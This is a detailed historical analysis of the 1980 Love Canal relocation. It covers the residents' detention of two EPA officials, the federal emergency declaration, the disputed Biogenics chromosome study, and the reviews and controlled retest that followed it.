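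The EPA then said that no agency would move anyone until other scientists had reviewed the report, which it expected them to do by 22 May. That morning, its doctors had told parents that moving away might be the only protection for their children. The residents at the press conference shouted that everyone agreed they were at risk, so the government should move them.

Each position made some sense on its own. When a parent asks how to protect a child, a doctor will tend to recommend caution, and an agency should want a review before it spends millions of dollars. But most of the families could not afford to follow the doctors' advice without the money that the agency was holding back. The EPA advised them to give up smoking and live less dangerously.

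The announcement also reached about 700 families in the outer streets, nearly all of whom had given no blood and had no appointment with the doctors. They learned that neighbours had damaged chromosomes, but the EPA held no public meeting to explain what this meant for them. The mayor of Niagara Falls said of the federal government, "It's like they dropped a bomb on this city". Gibbs sent Carter a telegram asking him to relocate every family.

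### The detention of 19 May

On Monday people came to the association's office because of the headline "White House Blocked Canal Pullout". About 100 gathered in the street, turned back cars that did not belong to residents and told the drivers the area was unsafe. Some burned the letters EPA into the grass. They wanted to know why the White House had said no and why the doctors had spoken only to the 36.

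Two EPA officials, Frank Napal, who handled press relations, and James Lucas, a doctor, came to answer them. By then the crowd had grown to about 200. Once the two officials were inside, residents surrounded the building and announced they would not let the men leave until the federal government helped the families move. Gibbs telephoned the White House. She and Quimby told reporters they were keeping the officials indoors "for their own protection".

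That claim had some merit, since the crowd eventually reached about 500, but Gibbs was leading the crowd. Iranian militants had been holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran since November, and on 23 April the association had started a campaign called "Free the Love Canal Hostages", in which residents wore red and described themselves as captives in their own country. Gibbs later told Retro Report that residents had reasoned that if Love Canal was safe to live in, the two officials could live there too.

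At about 9 p.m. Gibbs told the crowd that they had made their point and that their congressman, John LaFalce, was meeting Carter to ask for help. She asked them to approve the officials' release, and they voted for it by about 60 per cent to 40. She then gave the White House until noon on Wednesday, 21 May, to relocate the families, and said that otherwise the day's events would look like "a Sesame Street picnic" by comparison.

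Accounts differ slightly on how long the officials were held. The association and Retro Report give five hours, Time nearly six, and the Gazette about six. Nobody hurt the officials, and both said afterwards that nobody had openly threatened them. They also said that their superiors in Washington had underestimated how violent things might become. Both officials said they would not press charges, although the Justice Department was considering charges. On 23 May the association received a telegram from Napal, who signed himself "your friendly hostage" and said he missed Gibbs's oatmeal cookies.

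Administration officials met that Monday to discuss a possible evacuation and announced that they would not decide until a team of geneticists had reviewed the study.

On Tuesday evening hundreds of residents packed the Niagara County legislature to ask it to join the authority that was meant to buy their houses. It refused by 16 votes to 15, according to WIVB-TV. For two and a half hours residents demanded that the legislators explain themselves. Sheriff's deputies removed Gibbs three times and finally sealed off the chamber. The authority could still go ahead with the city and Wheatfield, which had voted to join the day before, but it had lost one of the bodies that might have shared the cost.

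### The emergency and its terms

At noon on Wednesday, as the deadline ran out, Gibbs learned in a call from Washington that the federal government would pay for any family in the area to leave for up to a year. Residents poured champagne over one another, and some loaded their cars and left within hours. The same day, the HHS panel reported that the chromosome study was an inadequate basis for judging damage to health.

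Carter had declared an emergency at Governor Carey's request, and Barbara Blum, the EPA's deputy administrator, announced the terms. According to the agency's press release of 21 May (EPA, 1980), the area ran from 93rd Street to 103rd Street and from Black Creek down to Frontier Avenue. About 700 families lived there, some 2,500 people. The association counted about 800 families and was pleased that the 240 households renting in the LaSalle housing project could also leave. The state plan to buy houses had not helped tenants, because they had no houses to sell.

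The federal and state governments would share the cost of the relocation under the federal disaster relief law. Families could have temporary housing rent-free for up to a year. Until the government found them housing, they could stay with relatives or in motels and claim the expense. The Justice Department asked Hooker to pay, and the company refused.

The first estimate of the federal cost was $3 million to $5 million, or roughly $4,000 to $7,000 per family. Time wrote that the bill might exceed $30 million. The two figures probably cover different things. A Buffalo newspaper, in an estimate that the association copied down on 22 May, put the temporary move at $3 million to $5 million and the purchase of homes at $25 million, a total close to Time's figure.

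The relocation was to last until the EPA completed long-range studies of exposure and health, which it promised within a few months. Researchers can measure chemicals or chromosomes in that time, but cancers take years to appear, so no study on that schedule could have told the families whether they had escaped the harm that the doctors warned them about on 17 May.

Many residents were disappointed after the champagne celebration. They had moved out temporarily before, then returned to the same houses. Gibbs told Time that the move was "not what we want", though it gave them somewhere clean to sleep while the government decided what to do. Asked on WIVB-TV what would happen if officials later told people to return, she predicted trouble. A family that had left on a doctor's advice, and knew that nobody would buy its house, had little reason to move back in. The offer was officially temporary,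 but the government would have found it very hard to reverse.

In early July both houses of Congress passed a measure to fund the purchase of homes. On 1 August the federal government agreed to give New York $15 million, half as a grant and half as a loan that the state would repay within three years. The Levin Center puts the total at $20 million in federal and matching state money, which would fit if the state added the roughly $5 million it had already set aside. The $20 million was enough to cover the $17.9 million of appraisals announced on the day of Picciano's report. On 1 October Carter came to Niagara Falls and signed the bill that made the relocation permanent for everyone who wished to leave, as most residents did.

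### Whether the study caused it

The chromosome study probably determined when the families left more than whether they left. The White House had been considering a temporary move since March, and the places Time listed for the evacuees in May included a nearby Army barracks, so officials seem to have used the plan they already had. Local objections remained, and officials might well have postponed the move again at the end of May, but after 17 May they could no longer do so quietly.

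Blum explained the decision differently, saying that the government was acting on "the cumulative evidence of exposure" to Hooker's waste and on mounting evidence of harm to health. She called the health studies preliminary but thought that together they suggested significant risks. She said the EPA would ordinarily wait for independent reviewers to confirm such findings before disrupting people's lives, but "this is not an ordinary situation", and prudence required moving the residents while better studies went ahead.

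As a principle this is reasonable. A family that moves out for a few months unnecessarily loses much less than one that stays in danger. But most of the evidence was old. By the end of February the government had Paigen's survey, the health department's findings on pregnancies, an estimate that residents' odds of cancer could be as high as 1 in 10, and air tests that found benzene in homes several blocks from the canal. None of it had led to a general evacuation. If the government had applied the same principle in February, the families would have left then.

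Besides Picciano's results, the only new health evidence that week came from Stephen Barron, a Buffalo neurologist who had tested the nerves of 33 residents and 20 people from elsewhere. He told residents his findings individually while the crowd outside was holding the two officials. Barron reported signs of nerve damage in 50 to 70 per cent of the residents. His study had a comparison group, which Picciano's lacked, but the study was small, and he presented it as a reason for further research. According to the association, EPA statisticians soon rejected much of his data.

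Blum did not mention chromosomes in the EPA's release. She also described the health studies as "performed by others", although her own agency had paid for the chromosome study, which had been in the news since Friday. She may have been referring to the laboratory that did the work. But the HHS panel rejected the study that day, so she had good reason to justify the relocation on other grounds if she wanted it to survive the panel's report.

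The order of events is strong evidence that the study did not persuade the government on its scientific merits. On 17 May and again on 19 May, officials said they would wait for the review before moving anyone. The review arrived on 21 May and went against the study, but officials moved the families anyway. The obvious candidates for what changed their decision between Monday and Wednesday are the detention, the deadline and the publicity.

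The study still mattered, because the protest grew out of it. Residents had picketed, marched and gone to jail since 1978, and had won only partial and temporary relocations. Five hundred people probably would not have surrounded the office that Monday if they had not just heard that a third of the people tested had damaged chromosomes, and that the White House had stopped the EPA from moving residents out. Steegmann, an anthropologist who studied the growth of Love Canal children that summer, gives much the same explanation in *History of Love Canal and SUNY at Buffalo's Response* (2001). Steegmann wrote that the findings and the way officials mishandled them set off a political firestorm that "burned off the last agency resistance".

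The way the EPA delivered the results may have mattered as much as the results themselves. The agency could have told the 36 people in private that the test could not predict their health, that nobody knew whether they differed from people elsewhere, and that it would repeat the work with controls. They would still have been alarmed, and someone would still have told the press, but parents would not have had a federal doctor's word that moving was the only protection. Once the EPA had given that advice, the government could keep the families in place only by persuading them that its own doctors had been wrong, and few residents would have believed that after two years of changing official positions.

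The lawsuit also made it awkward for the government to refuse to relocate the families. It was asking a court to make Hooker relocate them, a request that, according to the EPA, the government had made in no other case over a hazardous waste site. Hooker's lawyers could have asked why, if the danger was so serious, the government was leaving people there. Paying for the move made the government's request look sincere and gave it an expense to bill to the company. But the suit had been under way for five months without leading to a relocation, so it cannot explain why the decision came on 21 May.

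In the week of the declaration, Gibbs told WIVB-TV that the decision was "definitely" political, and that Carter needed votes in the presidential election and wanted to please New Yorkers and their governor. Critics of the relocation have suspected the same. ACOEL (2021), a post from the American College of Environmental Lawyers, cites Allan Mazur, author of a book on the rival accounts of Love Canal. Mazur noted that the relocation came only after a burst of national press coverage, and wondered whether Carter had the election and Governor Carey's support in mind.

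Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Carter lost New York's Democratic primary to Senator Edward Kennedy on 25 March, four days before the association first noted the White House plan. Kennedy later took up the residents' cause and had Whitenight and Quimby testify at a Senate hearing in June. But the agreement between Gibbs and her critics is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither had inside knowledge of the White House's decision and the explanation suited both. Gibbs saw it as showing that organised residents could force a president to act, while her critics took it to mean that the danger had not justified the expense.

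Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 22 May, the day after the declaration. The printed record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Love Canal, health studies and relocation* (1980), bears that date, but the Levin Center places the hearing on the day before the declaration. According to the association, the members wanted to know why help had taken so long and whether the decision was political or medical. Every federal official who testified said it rested on science.

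According to the Levin Center's summary, EPA officials conceded in their testimony that the chromosome study had no scientific basis. They said that the agency had asked for money for health tests in its 1981 budget, but that the White House budget office had refused. Federal health officials had tried to get the state to apply for a research grant, but it never did. The EPA's enforcement staff had needed a subpoena to get the state's health data. LaFalce told the members that the federal and state governments had spent their time in confrontation "at the expense of my people". On this evidence, the government had failed for two years to produce the studies that could have supported a scientific decision.

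The hearing also covered H.R. 7020, one of the bills for the cleanup fund later known as Superfund. The hearing's published abstract lists among its subjects the powers the bill would give the government to relocate people like those at Love Canal. Blum used the announcement on 21 May to press for the same legislation, saying that Americans would not be free of old toxic waste without it.

The relocation also set an expensive precedent. The EPA had told Congress in 1979 that it was considering lawsuits over 44 dumps, and people living near any of them could now ask for the same treatment. The EPA therefore ended its release by arguing that Love Canal was exceptional. It said that more people there were directly exposed to more chemicals at high levels than at any other abandoned site it knew of, and that Love Canal was the only waste site where a president had already declared an emergency.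 The pending Superfund bill gave the administration a reason to publicise a relocation, but through March and April it had avoided one for fear of similar claims. Congress passed the bill in December, seven months after the families began to leave.

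## The expert reviews, May to October 1980

Four sets of reviewers judged the Biogenics study between May and October 1980, and much of their disagreement comes from the different material they worked from. The HHS panel had only Picciano's written report. The EPA review panel had photocopies of his photographs. Margery Shaw, the Houston geneticist, had the photographs themselves and a few of the slides. The Thomas panel relied mainly on what other people had written.

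### The HHS panel's trip to Houston

The HHS panel had eight members, three of them cytogeneticists. Its chairman was Charles Carter, scientific director of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. According to Kolata, the members had serious doubts about the written report but wanted to see the data before reaching a conclusion. Carter spoke to the EPA and got the impression that if the panel flew to Houston, Picciano would talk to them and show them what he had.

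They flew on the night of 19 May, when residents in Niagara Falls released the two EPA officials. When they arrived, they learned that Picciano would not speak to them or release his data unless he could add someone of his choice to the panel. Carter negotiated late into the night with HHS officials and the Biogenics Corporation. The company finally insisted on Jack Kilian, Picciano's colleague in the benzene study at Dow. The panel found Kilian completely unacceptable and went home.

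Picciano told Kolata that it was "normal procedure in a scientific review" to appoint someone to the team or object to someone on it. Scientists do often ask for a rival to be left out. But Kilian had drawn conclusions about benzene from the same historical controls that Picciano used for Love Canal, so he would have been judging a comparison group on which his own work depended. The panel also wondered whether Kilian had some connection with Biogenics.

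The EPA shares the blame for the wasted trip. It had paid for the study, but it let eight scientists fly to Texas without making sure that its contractor would cooperate. Eight days later its own reviewers had copies of Picciano's photographs, so it was evidently possible to get material from him.

The government had said that it would decide nothing about relocation until the geneticists reported, so the panel had no time to keep negotiating and judged the written report alone. On 21 May it concluded that the study gave an "inadequate basis for any scientific or medical inferences" about whether living at Love Canal had exposed people to mutagens, substances that damage DNA. The panel ruled out even tentative or preliminary inferences, so the study could not be defended as only a pilot. The panel did not find that the residents' chromosomes were normal.

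### What each fault did to the result

The three cytogeneticists were Sheldon Wolff of the University of California at San Francisco, Arthur Bloom of Columbia University and Michael Bender of Brookhaven National Laboratory. All three agreed that the most glaring fault was the lack of concurrent controls, which alone made the results meaningless. They did not need the slides to reach this conclusion, because even with 36 sets of perfect photographs from Picciano, they would have had no controls to compare them with.

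Kolata's list of what the controls should have matched included geographic area. Picciano had used his historical controls at Dow in Texas, and they presumably lived there. Niagara Falls was a city of chemical plants, so its people might have had more chromosome damage than Texans even if they had never been near the canal. Even a real excess over the historical controls could therefore have come from the city's air or workplaces. Only controls from another part of Niagara Falls could have separated the canal's effect from the city's.

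Bloom stressed that the scorer should not know which cells came from exposed people, because "this is a very subjective science". Picciano knew that every slide came from Love Canal. If that influenced him, he would have counted too much damage. Such bias mostly affects doubtful cases, so it casts more doubt on his counts of ordinary breaks than on any large, obvious abnormality.

Controls would not necessarily have settled the panel's question about how Paigen had selected the residents. If she had chosen people partly because they were ill, and the controls were healthy, even a careful laboratory working blind could have found an excess of chromosome abnormalities unrelated to the canal.

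The old staining methods had a more limited effect. They did not invalidate the count of fragments, but they made it much less meaningful because nobody could trace where the fragments had come from.

Bloom also disputed what the EPA's doctors had told residents about their health. He told Kolata that it was "a scary thing to tell people they have chromosome breaks", but that breaks were "by no means a harbinger of cancer or birth defects". Jean French of the CDC pointed out that radiation is known to cause miscarriages and birth defects, but both are so common anyway that researchers had found no statistically significant increase even among the atomic bomb survivors, and an increase is harder still to show in a small population. According to Kolata, as many as half of all pregnancies may end in miscarriage, and nearly 11 per cent of children are born with genetic defects. At 11 per cent,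 100 births would produce about 11 affected children, give or take 3, so three extra cases in a neighbourhood could not be distinguished from chance. A normal-looking number of affected births would therefore have been a poor reason for reassurance, even though the chromosome results did not justify alarm.

### The EPA review panel and its photocopies

After the HHS panel's criticism, the EPA asked Roy Albert of New York University to organise its own panel. It met on 27 May, and two EPA officials, Sidney Green and Peter Voytek, sat in. This panel could look at chromosomes, but only in photocopies of photographs, and photocopiers of the time were bad at reproducing the shades of grey that scorers rely on.

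The panel concentrated on the supernumerary acentric fragments because the claim of an excess depended on them. According to Kolata, it saw nothing that qualified as one. Her sources also said that Picciano had used the term inconsistently, applying it in one cell to a chromosome 1 that had broken in half and in another to a different kind of break.

Chromosome 1, for example, is the largest human chromosome, and its centromere lies near the middle. If it breaks there, one half keeps the centromere and the other becomes an acentric fragment. That fragment is long but not extra, because the cell still has the same material it started with. If Picciano counted such fragments, he was mixing ordinary damage with the rare kind he said he had found. His estimate of 1 person in 100, which was for the rare kind alone, would then not apply.

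The EPA review panel found two further faults, according to passages that Shaw later cited. It rated the copied photographs as fair or poor in quality, and it called the absence of concurrent controls a very serious deficiency. It also considered Picciano's results to be well within normal limits. This was a much bolder claim than that of the HHS panel, which had said that nobody could draw a conclusion from the study.

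### Kolata's article in *Science*

Most scientists probably learned of both verdicts from Kolata's article in *Science* on 13 June. She opened by saying that the study "has been discredited" and that the EPA had needlessly terrified the residents. The line under her headline gave the opinion of "many experts" that the study had "close to zero scientific significance".

Kolata had better evidence about the HHS panel than about the EPA review panel. She quoted the HHS panel's written assessment and named the members she interviewed, but relied on unnamed sources for the EPA panel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polluted science at Love Canel* (1980), an editorial of 25 June, gives 13 June as the date on which the EPA panel sent its report to the agency. Kolata's article also came out on 13 June, so she must have written it before the report was delivered.

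This affects how far readers can rely on her most damaging sentence, which said the EPA review panel had concluded that supernumerary acentric chromosomes "exist only in the mind of Picciano". She did not put the phrase in quotation marks, and it reads more like a journalist's summary, or an angry remark by someone who was there, than a scientific panel's finding. The accusation of inconsistency also came from her sources. But the panel's general hostility is well attested. The Monitor reported that the panel disputed Picciano's claim to have found clear evidence of damage, and that reviewers found even his way of identifying damaged chromosomes unsatisfactory.

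The headline called the study both "botched" and a "false alarm". The reviewers had good grounds for the first description, but the second requires evidence that the residents did not have unusual chromosome damage. Without controls, the study could not show whether they did. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought the danger was over, although the experts' main complaint was that nobody had measured it properly.

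Kolata also reported a disagreement about whether such a study could be evidence. Picciano, Paigen and Stephen Gage of the EPA accepted that the lack of controls was a flaw, but said the study still gave some evidence that residents might have excessive damage. The critics replied that it was illogical to treat an unscientific study as evidence.

The critics went too far in principle. Doctors have discovered real hazards from a handful of patients with a very rare disease, without a control group, because existing records already showed how rare the disease was. Picciano was making the same kind of argument about his fragments, but no such records existed for them, and he could offer only his own memory. Finding fragments in 8 of 36 people was a good reason to check how often other people have them, which would have cost very little, but not to tell anybody about cancer.

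Residents distrusted the reviews. Phyllis Whitenight thought the government was trying to whitewash frightening data. Until the chromosome report, she had believed she was likely to stay free of cancer, and she told Kolata, "Now the fear comes back". Lois Gibbs said that residents saw the HHS panel's review as "almost an attempt to sabotage the report". They thought the government was manipulating the figures to make the risk look smaller. Their suspicion was mistaken about the missing controls, because that objection was sound. But the government had published the result, moved the families and rejected the result within five days, and Gibbs said that seeing it move people out had itself scared the residents badly.

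One member of the HHS panel, Ernest Hook, worked for the New York State health department, which the EPA had bypassed. He told Kolata, "I for one will never believe anything the EPA says or releases again" without peer review. His employer's quarrel with the EPA may have made him harsher, but the cytogeneticists from three other institutions had reached the same view of the study. An unnamed federal administrator complained that a public argument over the quality of the EPA's data could only please Hooker. The study had begun as a search for evidence against the company, but by June it was more useful to the company's defence.

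The Monitor blamed the EPA more than Picciano. It thought singling him out was unfair, because the agency had wanted the work done too quickly and superficially for him to do it properly. It called the study "advocacy science", the use of apparently scientific methods for political purposes, and quoted John Kemeny, who had led the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Kemeny had been appalled to meet people who, in support of a cause, would state with certainty things to which they could assign only a very small probability. The editorial ended by telling scientists to refuse assignments like this one.

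That last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with the Monitor's leniency towards Picciano. If scientists should refuse such work, he should have refused it. He may have had no controls because the EPA wanted the study done quickly and for little money, but that did not require him to write that Love Canal residents "are at an increased risk" of cancer. He could have delivered the counts, explained that they could not yet be interpreted and asked for another $10,000.

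### Shaw examines the photographs

In June, Picciano found a more sympathetic reviewer in Shaw, who had been in Australia and New Zealand from 9 May to 1 June and heard about the study only when she came home. Both worked in Houston, but they first met on 12 June, the day before Kolata's article appeared. Picciano offered her the photographs and slides that he had refused to show the HHS panel. He had therefore, in a sense, chosen his own reviewer, though unlike Kilian she had no earlier work to defend. *Science* printed her findings as a letter on 15 August, and the Thomas panel reprinted the letter in its report alongside Kolata's article.

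Shaw examined photographs of 151 dividing cells from the 36 residents. She rated 83 per cent as good to excellent and 17 per cent as fair or poor. Chromosomes become too short and thick when a technician leaves cells too long in the drug that stops them dividing, but most of these did not look that way. The EPA review panel had rated the same pictures much lower, but it had seen only photocopies, so her judgement is better on this point. However, she saw photographs of only about four of the roughly 250 cells Picciano had scored for each resident, and people usually photograph the clearest cells.

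Shaw read the ordinary damage differently from Picciano. She classed many of his chromatid breaks as mere gaps in the stain and counted fewer chromosome breaks. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if knowing where the slides came from had influenced Picciano, although two competent scorers can differ this much out of habit alone. The differences matter most for residents he had classed as abnormal without finding a fragment. If all eight people with fragments were among the 11 he classed as abnormal, the other three had received alarming news based on the kinds of damage he and Shaw disagreed about.

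She found their agreement on the rarer abnormalities "remarkable". She counted 28 long acentric fragments in the photographs. Eight were as long as the long arm of chromosome 2, the longest arm of any human chromosome, and nine were longer. None of the cells showed the severe damage that scientists see when they add a chromosome-breaking chemical directly to a culture.

The lengths help resolve the dispute about Picciano's category. Nine of the 28 fragments were too long to have come from a single break, so they were unusual whatever they were called. The other 19 were short enough to have been ordinary broken pieces. A technician had made a karyotype of every cell with a fragment, arranging pictures of its chromosomes by size, so Shaw could also check whether the cell had a full set without the fragment. Nine cells had a significant amount of material beyond the normal set, and two more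 probably did, so "supernumerary" was an accurate word for the fragments in those cells.

Picciano and his critics on the EPA review panel could therefore both have been partly right. He had seen some strange objects that really were extra, but he seems to have given the same name to some ordinary objects. The panel's sources gave Kolata examples of the ordinary ones, and she reported that all of them were ordinary. Shaw wrote that she could not agree that Picciano had imagined the fragments. She knew of at least two published photographs by other scientists that showed long acentric fragments.

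Shaw also examined 200 dividing cells under a microscope, on four slides that Picciano had not scored, and found three more long fragments. This is better evidence than the photographs because Picciano had not chosen the cells. If the 28 fragments were all he had found, the rate across the whole study was roughly 0.3 per 100 cells, and 200 cells from typical residents should have contained fewer than one. If all 28 came from the eight residents he had named, their rate was about 1.4 per 100 cells, and 200 of their cells should have contained about three. Shaw's count matches the second estimate, which suggests that some residents did have these fragments repeatedly, provided that the four slides came from those eight.

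None of this showed whether people elsewhere had them too, and on that question she, like Picciano, had only her memory to go by. She had slightly better evidence for ring chromosomes, a survey by Court Brown and colleagues that had found none in 12,264 cells from a random sample of people. They had grown 8,983 of those cells for about three days, which was close to the 9,102 cells Picciano had examined. But finding no rings in 9,000 cells is compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 9,000, so a few rings at Love Canal would not have been startling. Court Brown's subjects were also historical controls from a different laboratory, which made them an even looser comparison than Picciano's own controls.

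### Neither positive nor negative

Shaw wrote that Picciano's results were "neither positive nor negative" because there were no contemporary controls. She raised the same objection to the EPA review panel's conclusion. The panel had called the lack of controls a very serious deficiency but still called the results normal. She asked whether it was treating the study as a false alarm only because it disagreed with Picciano's conclusion, "even though both used historical controls".

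Her criticism is correct. A reviewer must know the normal limits to say that a count falls within them, and without concurrent controls those limits can come only from earlier work. The panel may have meant that Picciano's counts of ordinary breaks fell inside the range that other laboratories had published. That would be a fair point but a weak one, because laboratories differ so much in their methods and scoring that the published range is wide. An exposure could double the damage in a group of people without pushing them out of that range, so counts that looked ordinary did not rule out a large effect. Picciano's finding that the counts looked high was also inconclusive, since they could have looked high without any effect from exposure.

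The HHS panel's position, that nobody could infer anything, was thus the most defensible of the three, even though that panel had seen the least. Shaw's close look at the chromosomes did not weaken that position, but it did show that Picciano was a reasonably competent observer of rare abnormalities and that his critics had been wrong to suggest he had invented them.

She wanted scientists to carry out a well-designed, controlled study as soon as possible, with several laboratories taking part. Before anyone drew blood, the cytogeneticists were to agree on the design and on how they would interpret each possible result. Her list of things to settle included:

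- the culture conditions and the staining
- the control groups
- the number of people, the number of cells from each person and the number of laboratories
- how consistently one scorer reads the same slide twice, and how far different scorers disagree
- blind scoring of residents and controls

Statisticians and epidemiologists would also have to help. She thought that gathering more data before there was agreement would be a waste of time and would only cause the residents anxiety and anguish.

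Agreeing on the study's design and reviewers in advance would have prevented most of that summer's arguments. Picciano and the HHS panel fought over who should judge the data only after both sides knew his conclusions, when every proposed reviewer already looked like a friend or an enemy. Experts who have accepted a study's design also find it harder to reject the result because they dislike it. But waiting for cytogeneticists to agree would have delayed testing until the subjects no longer lived beside the canal. Families had been leaving since May, and according to the CDC, chromosome tests for chemical damage are most useful during exposure or soon after.

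Shaw ended by discussing what the results meant for health. She wrote that nobody could equate a ring chromosome in a blood cell with a cleft palate in a child. Chromosome damage was one sign in a poorly understood chain of random events, and scientists had to help regulators and the people they tested think in probabilities. She then distinguished the size of a risk from the decision to accept it. Americans had decided to accept 50,000 traffic deaths a year in order to have cars. They might accept 500,000 deaths a year from toxic chemicals or refuse to accept 5,000. Scientists should supply and interpret the data, and "the public should decide", but at Love Canal the public had been given an interpretation before there were data that could support one.

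### The Thomas panel

Governor Carey created the Thomas panel by executive order on 4 June, citing "conflicting and confusing reports of scientific findings". Its five physicians met four times in June and July and reported on 8 October. They asked for studies from federal agencies, Hooker, Paigen, the neurologist Stephen Barron and the Homeowners Association. They did not examine Picciano's slides, and their account of the chromosome dispute follows the published one. They overstated the evidence in one place, writing that Shaw had reviewed the slides behind the Biogenics report and confirmed its findings "in all essential details". She had worked mostly from photographs, counted fewer breaks than Picciano, and refused to call his results positive.

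The panel agreed with the study's critics on technical grounds, but described the matter as a major unresolved scientific controversy. It was angry about the EPA's conduct. It called the study "a paradigm of administrative ineptitude" and said the agency should never have launched such a poorly designed investigation. The EPA had not asked uninvolved scientists to review the plan before the study began or the results before releasing them. The panel considered this a disservice to the public and to the residents, who had so much at stake.

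The panel thought the damage might be permanent. It wrote that many residents had become so distrustful of government agencies that they would believe only the worst news about themselves. In his covering letter, Thomas added that the episode would make it harder to find out whether the canal had harmed people's health. A study comparing residents with controls needs residents who will volunteer and believe the results.

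Even so, the panel said there was "now no question" that someone urgently needed to do a proper chromosome study. Its physicians doubted the value of the test for individuals and small groups, and they did not know whether the damage Picciano claimed would be a reason for alarm even if it were real, but the public claim had made the question unavoidable. By October, Picciano, Paigen, the EPA, Shaw and the panel all wanted a larger study. Picciano and his sponsors thought the pilot had found something worth following up, while the panel thought it had raised a fear that only better work could settle.

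The panel was harder on pilot studies in general, concluding that small pilot experiments were not appropriate for a problem as large as Love Canal and that ambiguous results there were likely to do more harm than good. It had also reviewed Barron's nerve tests, and its copy of his report was much less dramatic than the account that had reached residents in May. Barron had found no statistically significant difference in how fast nerves carried signals between 35 residents and 20 matched controls. He described "trends within the data" towards slower signals and recommended a larger study.

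The panel's objection treats two very different studies as if they had the same fault. Barron had controls, and according to the panel he drew the right conclusion from his results. A scientist planning a large study needs to know how much people vary and how often the laboratory fails, and a small study is the cheapest way to learn both. The panel would have had a stronger case if it had objected to announcing pilot results as findings about the residents' health.

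It wanted officials to share what they knew without waiting until they were certain. It wrote that the public deserved "no less than the facts as we know them", even if those facts were incomplete and exposed the limits of the science. It wanted one joint group of federal and state scientists to make all public statements, and to claim no more than current knowledge supported. It also recommended several changes in how governments study hazardous waste.

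| Recommendation | Likely effect on the Biogenics study |
|---|---|
| Rigorous peer review of the design of every health study before it starts, on the model of the National Institutes of Health | Reviewers would almost certainly have demanded concurrent controls |
| One federal agency, either the CDC or the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, to decide on all such studies, whoever pays | The EPA could not have ordered the study on its own for a lawsuit |
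| No federal study without the consent of the state health authority, and preferably its active help | The state could have helped to find controls, or could have blocked the study |
| A standing panel of 10 to 15 scientists to advise on studies at the planning stage and examine reports before the state or a collaborating federal agency issues them | Independent scientists would have read the report before residents did, unless someone leaked it first |

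The most useful of these proposals was to review a study's design before the study starts. The main fault was visible in the plan, and a cytogeneticist could have pointed it out in an afternoon in January 1980, with almost no delay for the residents. Reviewing finished results takes longer, and alarming findings may leak within days while a committee reads them, as the leak of 16 May had shown.

The proposal to require the state's consent is harder to defend. The panel was right that the EPA should have consulted the state, but the health department was also a party to the dispute. It had drawn the line between the families who could leave and those who could not, and it had rejected Paigen's case for moving the line. Under the panel's rule, the department could have stopped outsiders from testing whether it had been right. The panel, which the governor had appointed, criticised the language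 the department had used in 1978 but did not discuss this conflict of interest.

It wrote that the EPA "has not demonstrated the capacity" to design and carry out rigorous health studies, and that another agency should therefore take the lead. On the chromosome study alone, this criticism is hard to dispute, since officials had approved a design without controls for a case worth $124.5 million.

Overall, the panel concluded that nobody had demonstrated that the chemicals had caused any acute illness, and that scientists had neither established nor ruled out long-term effects. Many residents took this as a claim that they were safe. Marie Pozniak, a homeowner, told Time that Love Canal was apparently the only place in the country where people could "eat, breathe and drink 240 poisonous compounds and be safe". Thomas called it "obviously a miserable place" and said he felt very sympathetic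 to the people there, but he objected to making decisions about the danger based on "fragmentary and poor science".

The CDC was one of the Thomas panel's two candidates for lead agency. The panel reported that over the following year the CDC planned to compare selected residents with matched people from elsewhere, using chromosome tests and other tests. The CDC had also begun offering medical examinations to any resident who wanted one. The panel was extremely concerned about these examinations and asked for close scrutiny of their purpose, because examinations done outside a careful research plan could produce more results that nobody knew how to interpret.

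## The controlled retest and later health studies

The CDC carried out the controlled study that Margery Shaw and the Thomas panel had called for, but it collected blood samples almost two years after Picciano had collected his. Between December 1981 and February 1982, it sampled 46 current and former residents and 44 matched controls from another part of Niagara Falls, according to the CDC's *Cytogenetic Patterns in Persons Living near Love Canal*. The scientists scored all the samples blind.

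Tests had found raised levels of chemicals in the air, water or soil at 12 houses directly beside the canal, and 29 of the 46 people had lived in seven of those houses in 1978. Picciano had tested the other 17 people in 1980.

Neither group differed significantly from the controls in chromosomal aberrations or sister chromatid exchanges. The aberrations that the scientists counted included supernumerary acentric fragments, the basis of Picciano's claim. They also looked for effects of sex, smoking, playing on the canal site and attending the school next to it. The only effect they found was that current smokers had more sister chromatid exchanges, as researchers elsewhere had already found. Heath, Nadel and colleagues (1984) reported the same results in *Cytogenetic findings in persons living near the Love Canal*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

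The controls also came from Niagara Falls, so the comparison could separate the canal's effect from that of the city's factories. But if the city's air had damaged chromosomes in both groups, the retest would not have revealed it.

Julian Preston of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Michael Bender of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who had sat on the HHS panel, took part in the retest. Bender had already dismissed Picciano's results as meaningless, so residents had some reason to doubt his neutrality. Blind scoring is the best answer to that doubt, because a scorer who wanted to find nothing would have had to discount doubtful fragments in residents and controls alike. That could have hidden a small difference, but it could not have made damaged residents look healthier than the controls.

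### What the retest could detect

The CDC concluded that the frequencies were "the same" at Love Canal as elsewhere in the city. This is a stronger claim than that they did not differ significantly, because a small study can miss a real difference.

The earlier invented example assumed one break per 100 cells and 100 cells per person. With those figures, the study would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 70 per cent in breaks. With only the 17 people from Picciano's study, breaks would have had to double for the same chance of detection. The smallest detectable rises were probably larger than these figures, because real people vary more than the example assumes and the 29 people from seven houses must have included many relatives.

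For fragments, however, Picciano had claimed a large effect, with rates of 22 per cent in residents and 1 per cent in other people. At those rates, about 10 of the 46 residents would have had a fragment, compared with perhaps one or none of the controls. A result of 10 against none has a p-value of about 0.001. If the laboratories scored as many cells as Picciano had, they would have been very unlikely to miss a difference that large.

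The smoking result also suggests that the laboratories worked competently, since they detected a known effect in a small group. But it concerns only sister chromatid exchanges, in which modest changes are easier to measure because the exchanges are so common. It is little evidence of how well the laboratories could detect rare breaks.

Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, called the retest well designed and criticised Picciano's study partly for its small numbers and use of volunteers. The retest's advantage was its controls and blinding; it had only ten more residents than Picciano's study and also depended on people who agreed to give blood.

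### What it could not settle about 1980

The CDC advised caution because much time had passed since 1978, when the families nearest the canal left and work to contain the waste began, and because nobody had measured how much of the chemicals each person had taken in.

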